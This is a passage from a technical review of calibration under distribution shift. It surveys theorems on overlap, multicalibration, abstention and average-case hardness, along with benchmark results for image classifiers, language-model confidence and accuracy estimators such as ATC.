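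Ge and colleagues argue that this assumption is becoming more realistic because modern models have enough parameters to represent almost any relationship. But a family large enough to contain the truth may also contain both of these curves. If we add a parameter for the slope beyond x = 1, the source contains no information about it, so the matrix I_S has no inverse and the bound no longer applies. The theorem thus needs a family large enough to include the true curve but small enough for the source to determine every parameter that matters on the target. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on conditions of this kind.

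Ge and colleagues also prove that when the model is wrong, maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer even when a weighted version finds the best fit on the target. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires a bounded density ratio, so weighting protects against a wrong model only where the source covers the target.

### Overlap in a representation

A children's hospital never sees an adult's X-ray, but children's X-rays may share many features with adults'. Suppose the probability of pneumonia given an X-ray depends only on the size of the shadows on the lungs. We can then estimate this probability for each shadow size from the children's records and average it over the adult X-rays that receive a given confidence. This identifies the calibration curve for adults as long as their shadow sizes also occur in the children's X-rays.

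Some evidence suggests that useful representations of this kind exist. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* discusses a benchmark where the source is black-and-white handwritten digits and the target is similar digits laid over colour photographs. None of the target images could occur in the source. Networks trained only on the source still reached more than 55% accuracy on the target. Adding unlabelled target images to their training raised accuracy above 80%, while networks trained on target labels reached more than 95%.

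The hard part is finding the right representation. Children's records cannot confirm that adults and children with the same shadow size are equally likely to have pneumonia, because that depends on adults' labels. Ruan and colleagues' theorem shows that a representation learned from the source alone cannot be useful on one unseen target without being worse than a constant representation on another. Labelled data from several training domains allow a partial test.

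### Calibration in several training domains

Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose using calibration to test whether a classifier relies on features whose meaning differs between domains. If 85% of patients with a predicted probability of illness of 0.9 are ill at one hospital and 95% at another, the classifier probably relies on such a feature.

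Suppose a classifier can use either a shadow on the lung or a mark that technicians add to X-rays. Predictions based on the shadow are right 75% of the time at each of two hospitals. Predictions based on the mark are right 90% of the time at the first hospital and 80% at the second. If we pool equal numbers of records from the two hospitals, a classifier that uses the mark and reports confidence 0.85 appears calibrated, but it is off by 0.05 at each hospital. A classifier that uses the shadow and reports 0.75 is calibrated at both. At a third hospital where technicians use the mark in the opposite way, the classifier that uses the mark might be right only 10% of the time, and it would then be overconfident by 0.75.

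This example goes beyond covariate shift, because the probability of pneumonia given the whole X-ray changes from one hospital to another, and only the relationship between pneumonia and the shadow stays the same.

Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier that is calibrated in every training domain is also invariant across them, meaning that each output corresponds to the same label frequency in all of them. Conversely, we can calibrate an invariant classifier in every training domain by relabelling its outputs, without increasing its squared error.

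Their main theorem gives conditions under which calibration in the training domains carries over to new ones. It assumes that the input features are normally distributed given the label. Some features have the same distribution given the label in every domain, while for the other k features, called unstable here, this distribution can change. If a linear classifier is calibrated in more than 2k training domains, and these differ from each other in a sufficiently general way, then it gives zero weight to every unstable feature. It is therefore also calibrated in every new domain of the same form. Each training domain adds an equation that the weights on the unstable features must satisfy, and with enough domains only zero weights satisfy them all. A similar theorem covers linear regression when the distribution of the causes of the outcome also shifts.

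With 100 unstable features, the theorem requires more than 200 training domains, while Office-Home has four. Without the assumptions of bell curves and a linear classifier, calibration in several domains guarantees calibration only on mixtures of those domains, which contain no new inputs. The guarantee also assumes that the stable features stay stable. If the shadow were reliable only 60% of the time at the third hospital, the classifier that uses it would be overconfident by 0.15, and records from the first two hospitals would not show this.

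The experiments tested whether calibrating across domains also helps in less idealised settings. The strongest method fine-tunes a network with a penalty for calibration error in each training domain. The table shows its effect on networks that had received standard training:

| Task | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land use in satellite images | Accuracy in the worst unseen region | 32.6% | 44.2% |
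| Tumours in tissue slides | Accuracy at an unseen hospital | 66.7% | 75.8% |
| Toxic online comments | Average accuracy across groups | 63.7% | 80.4% |

Wald and colleagues also trained 100 networks with each of three methods on digits whose colour was a misleading clue. Networks with lower calibration error in the training domains were much more accurate on the target (the correlation was −0.92). These results all measure accuracy on the target, so they don't show directly whether calibration carried over. Wald and colleagues describe their theorems as motivation for the method more than a full justification, because the theorems cover only linear models with unlimited data.

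Theorem 3.4 of *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* connects this approach with multicalibration. Suppose the training domains are pooled into one source, and H contains the density ratio of each domain to the pool. These ratios now depend on both the input and the label, so they can also describe changes in the label probabilities. By the theorem, a predictor is multicalibrated over H exactly when it is invariant across the domains, meaning that no single adjustment of its outputs would reduce its squared error in any domain.

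The theorem also covers approximate cases, which Wald and colleagues' result does not. If the average squared violation of multicalibration is at most α, adjusting the outputs can improve the squared error in any domain by at most 2√α, which is 0.02 for α = 0.0001. Like other forms of multicalibration, this one gives no guarantee for inputs that none of the training domains produces. Under covariate shift, the true label probabilities pass every test in H, but if the class is too rich in label-dependent ratios, there may be no predictor that passes.

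Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, measured calibration error on unseen domains directly. They trained a classifier on some domains, fitted temperatures on labelled data from others, and tested the result on a domain they had used for neither. One version fits a single temperature to all the calibration data. Another groups the calibration images by their features, fits a temperature to each group, and gives each test image the temperature of the nearest group. The table shows the ECE on DomainNet, a collection of pictures in 345 classes and six styles, arranged from least to most realistic:

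| Target | Temperature from training domains | One temperature from other domains | Temperature of nearest group | Temperature from target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 20.2% | 10.0% | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Infographics | 24.6% | 7.4% | 7.9% | 1.8% |
| Sketches | 17.1% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Clip art | 11.7% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 2.5% |
| Paintings | 16.8% | 5.9% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Photographs | 11.2% | 13.4% | 9.4% | 2.3% |

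Using additional domains helped a great deal for most targets, but the nearest-group method had its highest errors on quick drawings and photographs, which are at opposite ends of the range of realism. Gong and colleagues attribute this to poorer overlap, since targets at the ends aren't surrounded by other styles as those in the middle are. They inferred the overlap from how realistic the pictures look, without measuring it. For photographs, a single temperature from the other domains gave a higher error than the uncalibrated classifier's ECE of 11.8%.

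On Office-Home, averaging the outputs of their methods gave a mean ECE of 6.5%, compared with 8.7% without calibration and 3.9% with target labels. The published averages for two methods that use unlabelled target data were 9.8% for Pampari and Ermon's weighted temperature scaling and 15.4% for TransCal. Those figures come from other classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that labels from a few varied domains can improve calibration more than unlabelled data from the target.

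### When matched representations mislead

When a representation has the same distribution in both domains and gives a small source error, success on the target may seem assured. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give a simple counterexample:

1. The source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0, and those above −0.5 have label 1. The target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2, and those below 1.5 have label 1. The rule "label 1 between −0.5 and 1.5" is correct in both domains.
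2. The representation adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are now spread evenly from 0 to 1, so they match perfectly.
3. In the representation, source inputs have label 1 in the upper half of the range, and target inputs have label 1 in the lower half. Any classifier that uses the representation is therefore right in exactly one domain at each point, and its source and target errors add up to 1.

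A classifier that makes no errors on the source is therefore wrong on every target input. If its confidence is always 1, its calibration error is 0 on the source and 1 on the target. The covariate shift assumption holds for the original inputs but not for the representation.

Matching representations also causes errors whenever the two domains have different proportions of labels. Suppose half of the source inputs and 90% of the target inputs have label 1. If the representations match, a classifier predicts label 1 equally often in both domains, so its two error rates add up to at least 0.4. The average predicted probability of label 1 is also the same in both domains, while the true rates are 0.5 and 0.9. Calibration error is never smaller than the gap between the average prediction and the true rate, so the two calibration errors also add up to at least 0.4. Zhao and colleagues prove a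 general lower bound on the sum of the error rates that also covers representations that match only partly, but it gives only about 0.07 in this example.

The effect was tested on digit datasets with different label proportions, using a network trained to make the domains indistinguishable. In four source-target pairs, target accuracy rose quickly in the first few rounds and then gradually fell, even though source accuracy kept improving.

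*Support and Invertibility* gives an example where unlabelled target data cannot reveal which of two representations is right. Inputs are points in a square, and the label is 1 in the upper half. The source occupies the upper left and lower right quarters, and the target occupies the other two. In the source, a point is in the upper half exactly when it is in the left half, so a classifier can make no errors there using either the vertical or the horizontal position alone. Each position has the same distribution in both domains. On the target, however, the classifier that uses vertical position is always right, and the one that uses horizontal position is always wrong.

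A perfect shared representation exists in this example, so assuming that one exists is not enough, and we also have to know which one it is.

The paper also proves a bound on the target error with three parts: the weighted source error, the lack of overlap in the representation, and a term for information the representation discards. The last term depends on target labels, so we cannot measure it. It is zero if the representation is *invertible*, meaning we can recover the original input from it. But an invertible representation cannot create overlap that the inputs lack, because it never gives two different inputs the same value.

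### Declining to answer

Instead of extrapolating, a classifier can decline to answer when the source does not settle the label. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, prove guarantees for this approach that hold for any pair of input distributions, even if they share no inputs. The learner receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. With high probability, two rates must both be at most ε:

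- the share of target inputs that the learner answers wrongly
- the share of source inputs that it declines

The limit on declining applies to the source because no useful limit is possible on the target in general. If every target input is unlike anything in the source, declining all of them may be the only safe choice. The share of target inputs declined is at most ε plus the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the two domains' probabilities for the same set of inputs. This distance is 1 when the domains share no inputs, so the bound then allows the learner to decline everything.

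The guarantee does assume something about the target labels. Each input must have one fixed label, and the labels in both domains must follow a single rule from a known class with a finite VC dimension. The algorithm uses this assumption as follows:

1. Train a classifier h on the source.
2. Look for another rule in the class that agrees with h on nearly all source inputs but disagrees with it on many of the target inputs that h still answers.
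3. If there is one, decline all inputs on which the two disagree, and repeat the search.
4. Stop when no such rule remains.

The true rule agrees with h on nearly all of the source. If h were wrong on many of the target inputs it answers, the true rule would be a candidate in step 2, and the search would not have stopped.

A learner that can decline to predict needs unlabelled target inputs. Suppose the true rule gives label 1 inside some interval of numbers, and every source label is 0. The interval could lie between any two neighbouring source inputs, so without target data the learner would have to decline in every gap, and therefore on nearly all future source inputs. Unlabelled target inputs let it decline only in the gaps that contain many of them.

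The choice of class determines how much of the target the learner can answer on. In the alternating grid, thresholds that fit the source give the same label to all but one target point, so a learner that assumes a threshold can answer almost everywhere. Nearly all its answers would be wrong if every target label were 1, but that case violates the assumption. If the class allowed every possible labelling, the learner would have to decline to answer on every target point.

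The data requirements are also higher than usual. For a class of VC dimension d, the achievable ε is about √(d/n), compared with d/n when the domains are the same, so reaching ε = 0.01 takes on the order of 100 times as much data. Goldwasser and colleagues show that this difference is unavoidable. The computation is also harder, since step 2 requires finding a nearly best rule for data that may not fit any rule. *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Kalai and Kanade, 2021) gives an algorithm that reduces this difficulty. It separates the inputs by predicted label, then trains classifiers within each part to pick out inputs that clearly come from the target, and declines to predict on those. It needs only a learner that can avoid one kind of mistake, such as false positives. Kalai and Kanade prove that any method with the same guarantee must solve a problem at least as hard.

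The guarantee allows calibration error to exceed ε. Because labels are free of noise, the learner can report confidence 1 for each answer, and its calibration error is then its error rate among the inputs it answers. But ε limits wrong answers as a share of all target inputs, answered or not. If ε is 0.01 and the learner answers only 5% of target inputs, a fifth of its answers could be wrong, for a calibration error of 0.2.

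Noise further weakens the protection that abstention offers. Suppose some rule in the class is wrong on at most a fraction η of inputs in each domain. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no learner can then guarantee a combined rate of errors and declined inputs below the order of √η. Up to a constant factor, this limit is 0.1 for η = 0.01 and about 0.45 for η = 0.2. In tasks where even the best prediction is often wrong, declining to answer therefore offers little protection in the worst case. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) also studies learning with abstention when no rule fits perfectly.

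In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on lower-case handwritten letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. Most of the letters it declined to classify were capitals, and it was highly accurate on the rest. They warn against using the method where declining to classify would be unfair. For example, a system trained mainly on light-skinned faces might decline to classify dark-skinned faces much more often. In such cases, they recommend collecting more varied training data, even at greater expense, or not using machine learning at all.

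## Do real shifts behave as badly as the worst case?

The impossibility proofs rely on label rules that few people expect to meet. In Ben-David and colleagues' grid, every target point may have the opposite label from its neighbours in the source. The proofs show that every algorithm fails on some such target, but not that such targets are common. A hospital cares about how a classifier performs on its own patients, not in the worst case. Trained networks also often report lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs. One could therefore accept the theorems and still think they matter little in practice.

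### Averaging over possible worlds

Dong, Liu and Mao (2025), in *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, replace the worst case with an average. They draw one situation at random from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible situations. Each situation consists of a source, a target and a rule that gives every input one fixed label in both domains. The learner knows the prior but not which situation was drawn, and receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs.

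The source labels rule out some label rules. Updating the prior on the data gives each target input x a probability r(x) of having label 1. The best prediction is the more probable label, so the lowest achievable error, averaged over the rules that remain possible, is

e* = average over target inputs of the smaller of r(x) and 1 − r(x)

Their measure of difficulty, the *posterior target label uncertainty*, averages the entropy of the label instead:

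U = average over target inputs of −r(x) log₂ r(x) − (1 − r(x)) log₂(1 − r(x))

The entropy is 0 when the label is certain and 1 bit when both labels are equally likely. For two labels, they prove that every learner's average error is at least

U²/4 + (e*)²

With k > 2 labels, the bound is (U − 1)/log₂(k − 1). The two-label bound adds little in practice, because anyone who knows r(x) well enough to compute U can also compute e* exactly.

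In one of their examples, the inputs lie on a circle. A straight line through the centre separates label 1 from label 0, and every direction of the line is equally likely. The source is the lower right quarter of the circle. Suppose that all its labels are 1, and consider two possible targets:

- **The upper left quarter.** Each point here is directly opposite a source point, and opposite points always have different labels. Every label must therefore be 0, so U and e* are both 0.
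- **The upper right quarter.** The line crosses this quarter, and the crossing point is equally likely to be anywhere in it. A point a quarter of the way along from the source has label 1 with probability 0.75, and a point three quarters of the way along has label 1 with probability 0.25. The best learner predicts 1 in the nearer half and 0 in the farther half, with an average error of 0.25. U is about 0.72 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.19.

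Neither target overlaps the source, so a worst-case analysis treats them alike. Under this prior, one is trivial and the other moderately hard.

Difficulty can also change gradually. In another example, inputs above a cutoff have label 1. The cutoff is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, and the target inputs are spread evenly over the same range. If the source contains only inputs below −1 or above 1, the best average error is 0.25. If the source extends inwards to −0.5 and 0.5, the best average error falls to about 0.06, although half of the target still lies outside the source.

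### What the prior does for calibration

Dong, Liu and Mao study classification error, but the circle also illustrates what an average-case guarantee means for calibration. Suppose a predictor for the upper right quarter reports the probability of the more likely label as its confidence. It reports 0.80 at two points, one 20% of the way along, where it predicts 1, and one 80% of the way along, where it predicts 0. With probability 0.6, the line crosses between these points and both predictions are right. Otherwise exactly one is right. The average accuracy at confidence 0.80 is therefore 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.80, and the same calculation shows that average accuracy equals confidence at every other level.

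So the predictor is perfectly calibrated over the whole family of situations. But a hospital faces only one of them, where the accuracy at confidence 0.80 is either 1 or 0.5. The calibration error, averaged over all confidences, is between 0.125 and 0.25 wherever the line falls.

The prior also contains information about the target that the source data could not supply. The upper left quarter is easy only because the prior restricts the boundary to a straight line through the centre. Suppose we give a probability of 0.3 to a different rule that labels every case in that quarter 1 and leaves the source labels unchanged. Both rules fit the source equally well, so collecting more source cases does not change that probability, and the lowest average error we can achieve there is 0.3.

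A prior can even make unlabelled inputs informative about labels. In another example by Dong, Liu and Mao, the source lies on one vertical segment and the target on another, and the label boundary always passes through the middle of the target segment. A learner can find that middle from unlabelled target inputs and use labelled source data to tell which side has label 1, so the best error is 0. Covariate shift alone does not imply this link between where the inputs lie and how their labels change.

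Dong, Liu and Mao write that the prior should reflect what the practitioner knows about how the source, target and label rule are linked, and they acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify it precisely. Their analysis treats overlap as a matter of degree rather than as present or absent, but that degree depends on assumptions that source data cannot test wherever the target lies outside the source.

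### Image classifiers under shift

*Can you trust your model's uncertainty?*, by Ovadia and colleagues in 2019, was an early large study of calibration under shift in practice. Garg and colleagues cite it for the finding that networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on a new domain.

Their own experiments show how much the size of the problem varies. They compared each network's mean confidence on a target with its accuracy there. By Afrin and Shihab's lemma, the calibration error is at least as large as this gap. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, before and after temperature scaling on source data:

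| Target | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon product reviews | 8.0 | 2.4 |
| Natural variants of ImageNet | 18.1 | 6.0 |
| Satellite images | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 18.3 | 10.5 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 35.7 | 26.1 |

In the last row, each class contains different subgroups in training and testing. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. Source calibration reduced the gap in every row, leaving only a small gap on the reviews but most of the original gap on new subgroups. However, it nearly doubled the error in Park and colleagues' test on pictures of office objects.

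Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, tested more recent models on more realistic shifts. They trained 420 networks for eight tasks, using images such as mammograms from different scanners, tissue slides with different stains and wildlife photographs from different places. Networks fine-tuned from *foundation models*, which are already trained on very large image collections, were better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch, regardless of the calibration method. A comparison across sizes suggested that the benefit came from the earlier training rather than from model size.

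Roschewitz and colleagues also modified temperature scaling by mixing pictures of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, into the source calibration data. They used about one texture picture for every ten source images and labeled each texture with equal probability for every class. Fitting these labels requires less confident predictions, so adding the textures raises the temperature and lowers confidence on all images. This improved single networks' calibration under shift on all eight tasks.

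The method works if the network would otherwise be overconfident on the target, but source data do not show how overconfident it would be. On several tasks, the method made calibration noticeably worse on the source, where accuracy had not fallen. It also often worsened calibration under shift for groups of three networks whose outputs were averaged, possibly because averaging already tends to lower confidence and the method lowered it further.

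One method designed for shifts adjusts the temperature for each image according to how far the image lies from the training data. It greatly improved calibration on mammograms but had little effect on three other tasks. When combined with some calibration methods, it made calibration on tissue slides worse.

### Language models on unfamiliar questions

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained language models to state a probability that their answer is correct, using only maths problems with numerical answers. Each model gives one probability before it reasons and another after it has answered. They trained the first using the model's success rate over several attempts at the same problem, and the second using whether that answer was right. They chose the final version of each model using maths questions alone, then tested it on other subjects without further changes.

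The table shows the ECE of the model with 30 billion parameters. GPQA contains difficult multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA contain factual questions. The comparison methods are simplified versions of earlier methods that prompt for a single probability.

| Questions | Accuracy with CALIBER | CALIBER | Asked only before reasoning | Asked only after answering | No calibration training |
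|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (source) | 81.7% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 2.7% | 13.7% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 2.5% | 19.0% | 10.0% | 24.8% |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 11.1% | 18.3% | 11.9% | 29.8% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 39.9% | 75.6% | 37.4% | 88.7% |

Calibration held on GPQA, although accuracy fell by more than 20 points. The test has only 198 questions, so the true calibration error could be a few points higher, but confidence still clearly adjusted to the new subject. On SimpleQA it adjusted too little. By Afrin and Shihab's lemma, CALIBER's mean confidence there was at most 45%, down from about 80% on maths, while accuracy fell much further, to about 5%. Confidence was still somewhat useful, since a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 67% of the time.

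Results on maths, the source domain, would not have shown which method to trust. The calibration errors of CALIBER and the method that asks for confidence only before reasoning differ by 0.1 points on maths and by 16.5 points on GPQA. The second method's accuracies on the four sets were 82.8%, 61.4%, 62.1% and 4.9%. A model that always reported 80.5% confidence, with those same accuracies, would have almost exactly the same four calibration errors as the second method.

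A variant with the two training signals exchanged had a similar problem. In the smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, its calibration error was slightly lower than CALIBER's on maths (2.4% against 2.8%) but much higher on SimpleQA (52.9% against 29.6%).

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also found partial transfer. Corrections fitted on one set of questions reduced a version of ECE on every other set, but by very different amounts. For confidence expressed in words, a correction fitted on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test, lowered the error on MMLU, a broad exam, by 0.039, compared with 0.079 for a correction fitted on MMLU itself. But a correction fitted on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, lowered the error on SQuAD 2.0 by 0.149, slightly more than one fitted on SQuAD 2.0 did.

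*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) calibrated models on maths questions in some languages and tested them in others. Its best method had an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the models' token probabilities. A second version, which was well calibrated without a shift, did worse than the token probabilities when the type of maths question changed. According to the paper, its distribution-free guarantee no longer applies once the questions shift.

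### Estimating accuracy without target labels

If networks lower their confidence on harder inputs, even by the wrong amount, the drop may still reveal how much accuracy has fallen. Garg and colleagues use this idea in *Average Thresholded Confidence*, or ATC:

1. Give every prediction a score, such as its confidence or the negative entropy of the class probabilities.
2. On held-out source data, measure the classifier's accuracy and find the threshold that the same share of cases exceeds. If the classifier is right on 80% of source cases, 80% of them should score above the threshold.
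3. Apply this threshold to unlabelled target inputs. The share that scores above it is the estimated target accuracy.

If only 55% of target inputs score above the threshold, the estimate is 55%. The confidences do not have to be calibrated, because the method uses only whether each one is above the threshold.

On the five targets in the table of confidence gaps, the entropy version of ATC was off by an average of 1.6, 0.8, 2.7, 4.2 and 11.4 percentage points, in the table's order. It was more accurate than mean confidence on all five, and very accurate on natural variants of ImageNet. New subgroups were again the hardest case, and in a collection of non-living objects they raised its average error to 18.3 points.

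A toy model from the same paper shows why the method can work. Suppose a classifier adds two numbers. The first measures a shadow on the lung and is spread evenly from 1 to 5 for patients with pneumonia and from −5 to −1 for patients without it. The second is +2 or −2, depending on a technician's mark. The classifier predicts pneumonia when the sum is positive, and its confidence grows with the sum's distance from zero.

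When the mark agrees with the diagnosis, the sum is at least 3 from zero and the prediction is always right. When the mark disagrees, the prediction is wrong for shadow sizes from 1 to 2, and the sum is within 0.5 of zero for sizes from 1.5 to 2.5. Each range contains a quarter of the cases where the mark disagrees. If the mark agrees in 90% of source cases, the error rate is 2.5%, and ATC sets its threshold at a distance of 0.5 from zero. At a hospital where the mark agrees in only 20% of cases, the error rate is 20% and 20% of cases fall below the threshold, so ATC's estimate is exact, as it is for any other rate of agreement.

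Now suppose this hospital sees only small shadows, from size 1 to 2. Every prediction with a misleading mark is wrong, so the true error rate is 80%. Only half of those predictions fall below the threshold, so ATC estimates an error rate of 40%. Garg and colleagues point out that narrowing the range of the reliable feature can bias ATC in this direction. Covariate shift and overlap both hold in this example, so the weighting formula would give the right answer with enough source data. Garg and colleagues' Proposition 1 implies that no refinement can make ATC work on every shift.

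### Later tests of these estimators

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, estimate the error rate from the full set of class probabilities. They calculate the smallest total change that would turn the predicted probabilities on the target into definite labels in the same proportions as the source labels. Their estimate is half the average change.

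Suppose two labels are equally common in the source, and the classifier gives label 1 a probability of 0.8 on every target input. The error rate estimated from mean confidence is 20%. Matching the source's equal label proportions requires moving half of the predictions from 0.8 to 1 and the other half to 0. The average move is 0.5, so this method estimates an error rate of 50%. That estimate is correct if the labels are still equally common in the target. If 80% of the target labels are 1, the true error rate is 20% and the estimate is 30 points too high.

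Lu and colleagues state that their method assumes label proportions do not change. They tested it on three image collections with artificial corruptions such as fog and blur, which leave those proportions unchanged. The average errors were 1.8, 2.8 and 2.9 percentage points, compared with 4.6, 4.5 and 5.1 for ATC.

In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (2026), Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested ATC on 197 shifts, using networks trained on data where some classes were rare. Its estimates were off by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 7.3 for temperature scaling. They then gave each predicted class its own threshold, because networks tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. This reduced ATC's average error to 3.5 points, or 2.9 when they also fitted a temperature for each class.

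The estimates were much worse when the label proportions changed sharply. On a target containing only the two rarest of ten classes, standard methods were off by an average of 27.0 points, and the versions with separate settings for each class were off by 21.7.

An accurate estimate of overall accuracy is also weak evidence about the calibration curve, because errors at different confidence levels can cancel. Gupta and Ramdas's stricter definition requires the precision for each class, meaning the accuracy among predictions of that class. In Li and colleagues' tests, standard methods' estimates of precision were off by an average of 31.2 points, and using separate settings for each class reduced the error only to 27.0.

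*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) combines the predictions of two models into a new score but still sets an ATC-style threshold on source data. *ODD* (2025) also measures how often accuracy estimates exceed the true value, which is useful because an overestimate may lead someone to deploy a classifier that does not work.

### What benchmark results can support

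Many of these benchmarks do not isolate covariate shift. In four of the eight tasks in Roschewitz and colleagues' study, class frequencies also differ between source and target. Poor calibration on these tasks may therefore come from label shift, which even exact density ratios for the inputs would not correct.

The language tests come closer to covariate shift without overlap, because a question has the same correct answer whichever collection it appears in, and a set of maths problems contains almost no trivia. But Finlay and colleagues matched answer letters on GPQA and used another language model to judge the answers on TriviaQA and SimpleQA, so some of the measured difference could come from the judge. The tests on new subgroups of familiar classes also resemble covariate shift with unsupported inputs, and mean confidence and ATC both made their largest errors on those tests.

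Good results on some shifts support trust only on similar shifts, and it can be hard to know in advance which ones are similar. Of the 197 shifts in Li and colleagues' test, 190 were artificial corruptions of two related image collections, and only seven were skin-lesion datasets from other institutions. Someone who had seen CALIBER's result on GPQA would have had reason to trust its confidence on other subjects, but would have been badly misled on SimpleQA.

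Garg and colleagues tested whether labelled data from one kind of shift helps with another. They took an estimator based on the fall in mean confidence and corrected it using labelled targets with familiar subgroups of living things. On new subgroups, the correction reduced the estimator's average error from 24.4 points to 13.3. ATC, without this correction, was off by 10.2 points. The relationship between confidence and accuracy had changed with the kind of shift, so labels from earlier targets were of limited help.

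A bad benchmark result is not an instance of the impossibility theorem either. The theorem compares two possible worlds, only one of which a benchmark contains, and concerns errors that no algorithm can rule out. A particular method may fail for reasons that a better one would avoid. On SimpleQA, the 30-billion-parameter models that Finlay and colleagues compared had calibration errors from 37% to 94%, so much of the error in the worst of them was avoidable. A more cautious method also avoided the false certificates in the SQuAD to NewsQA test.
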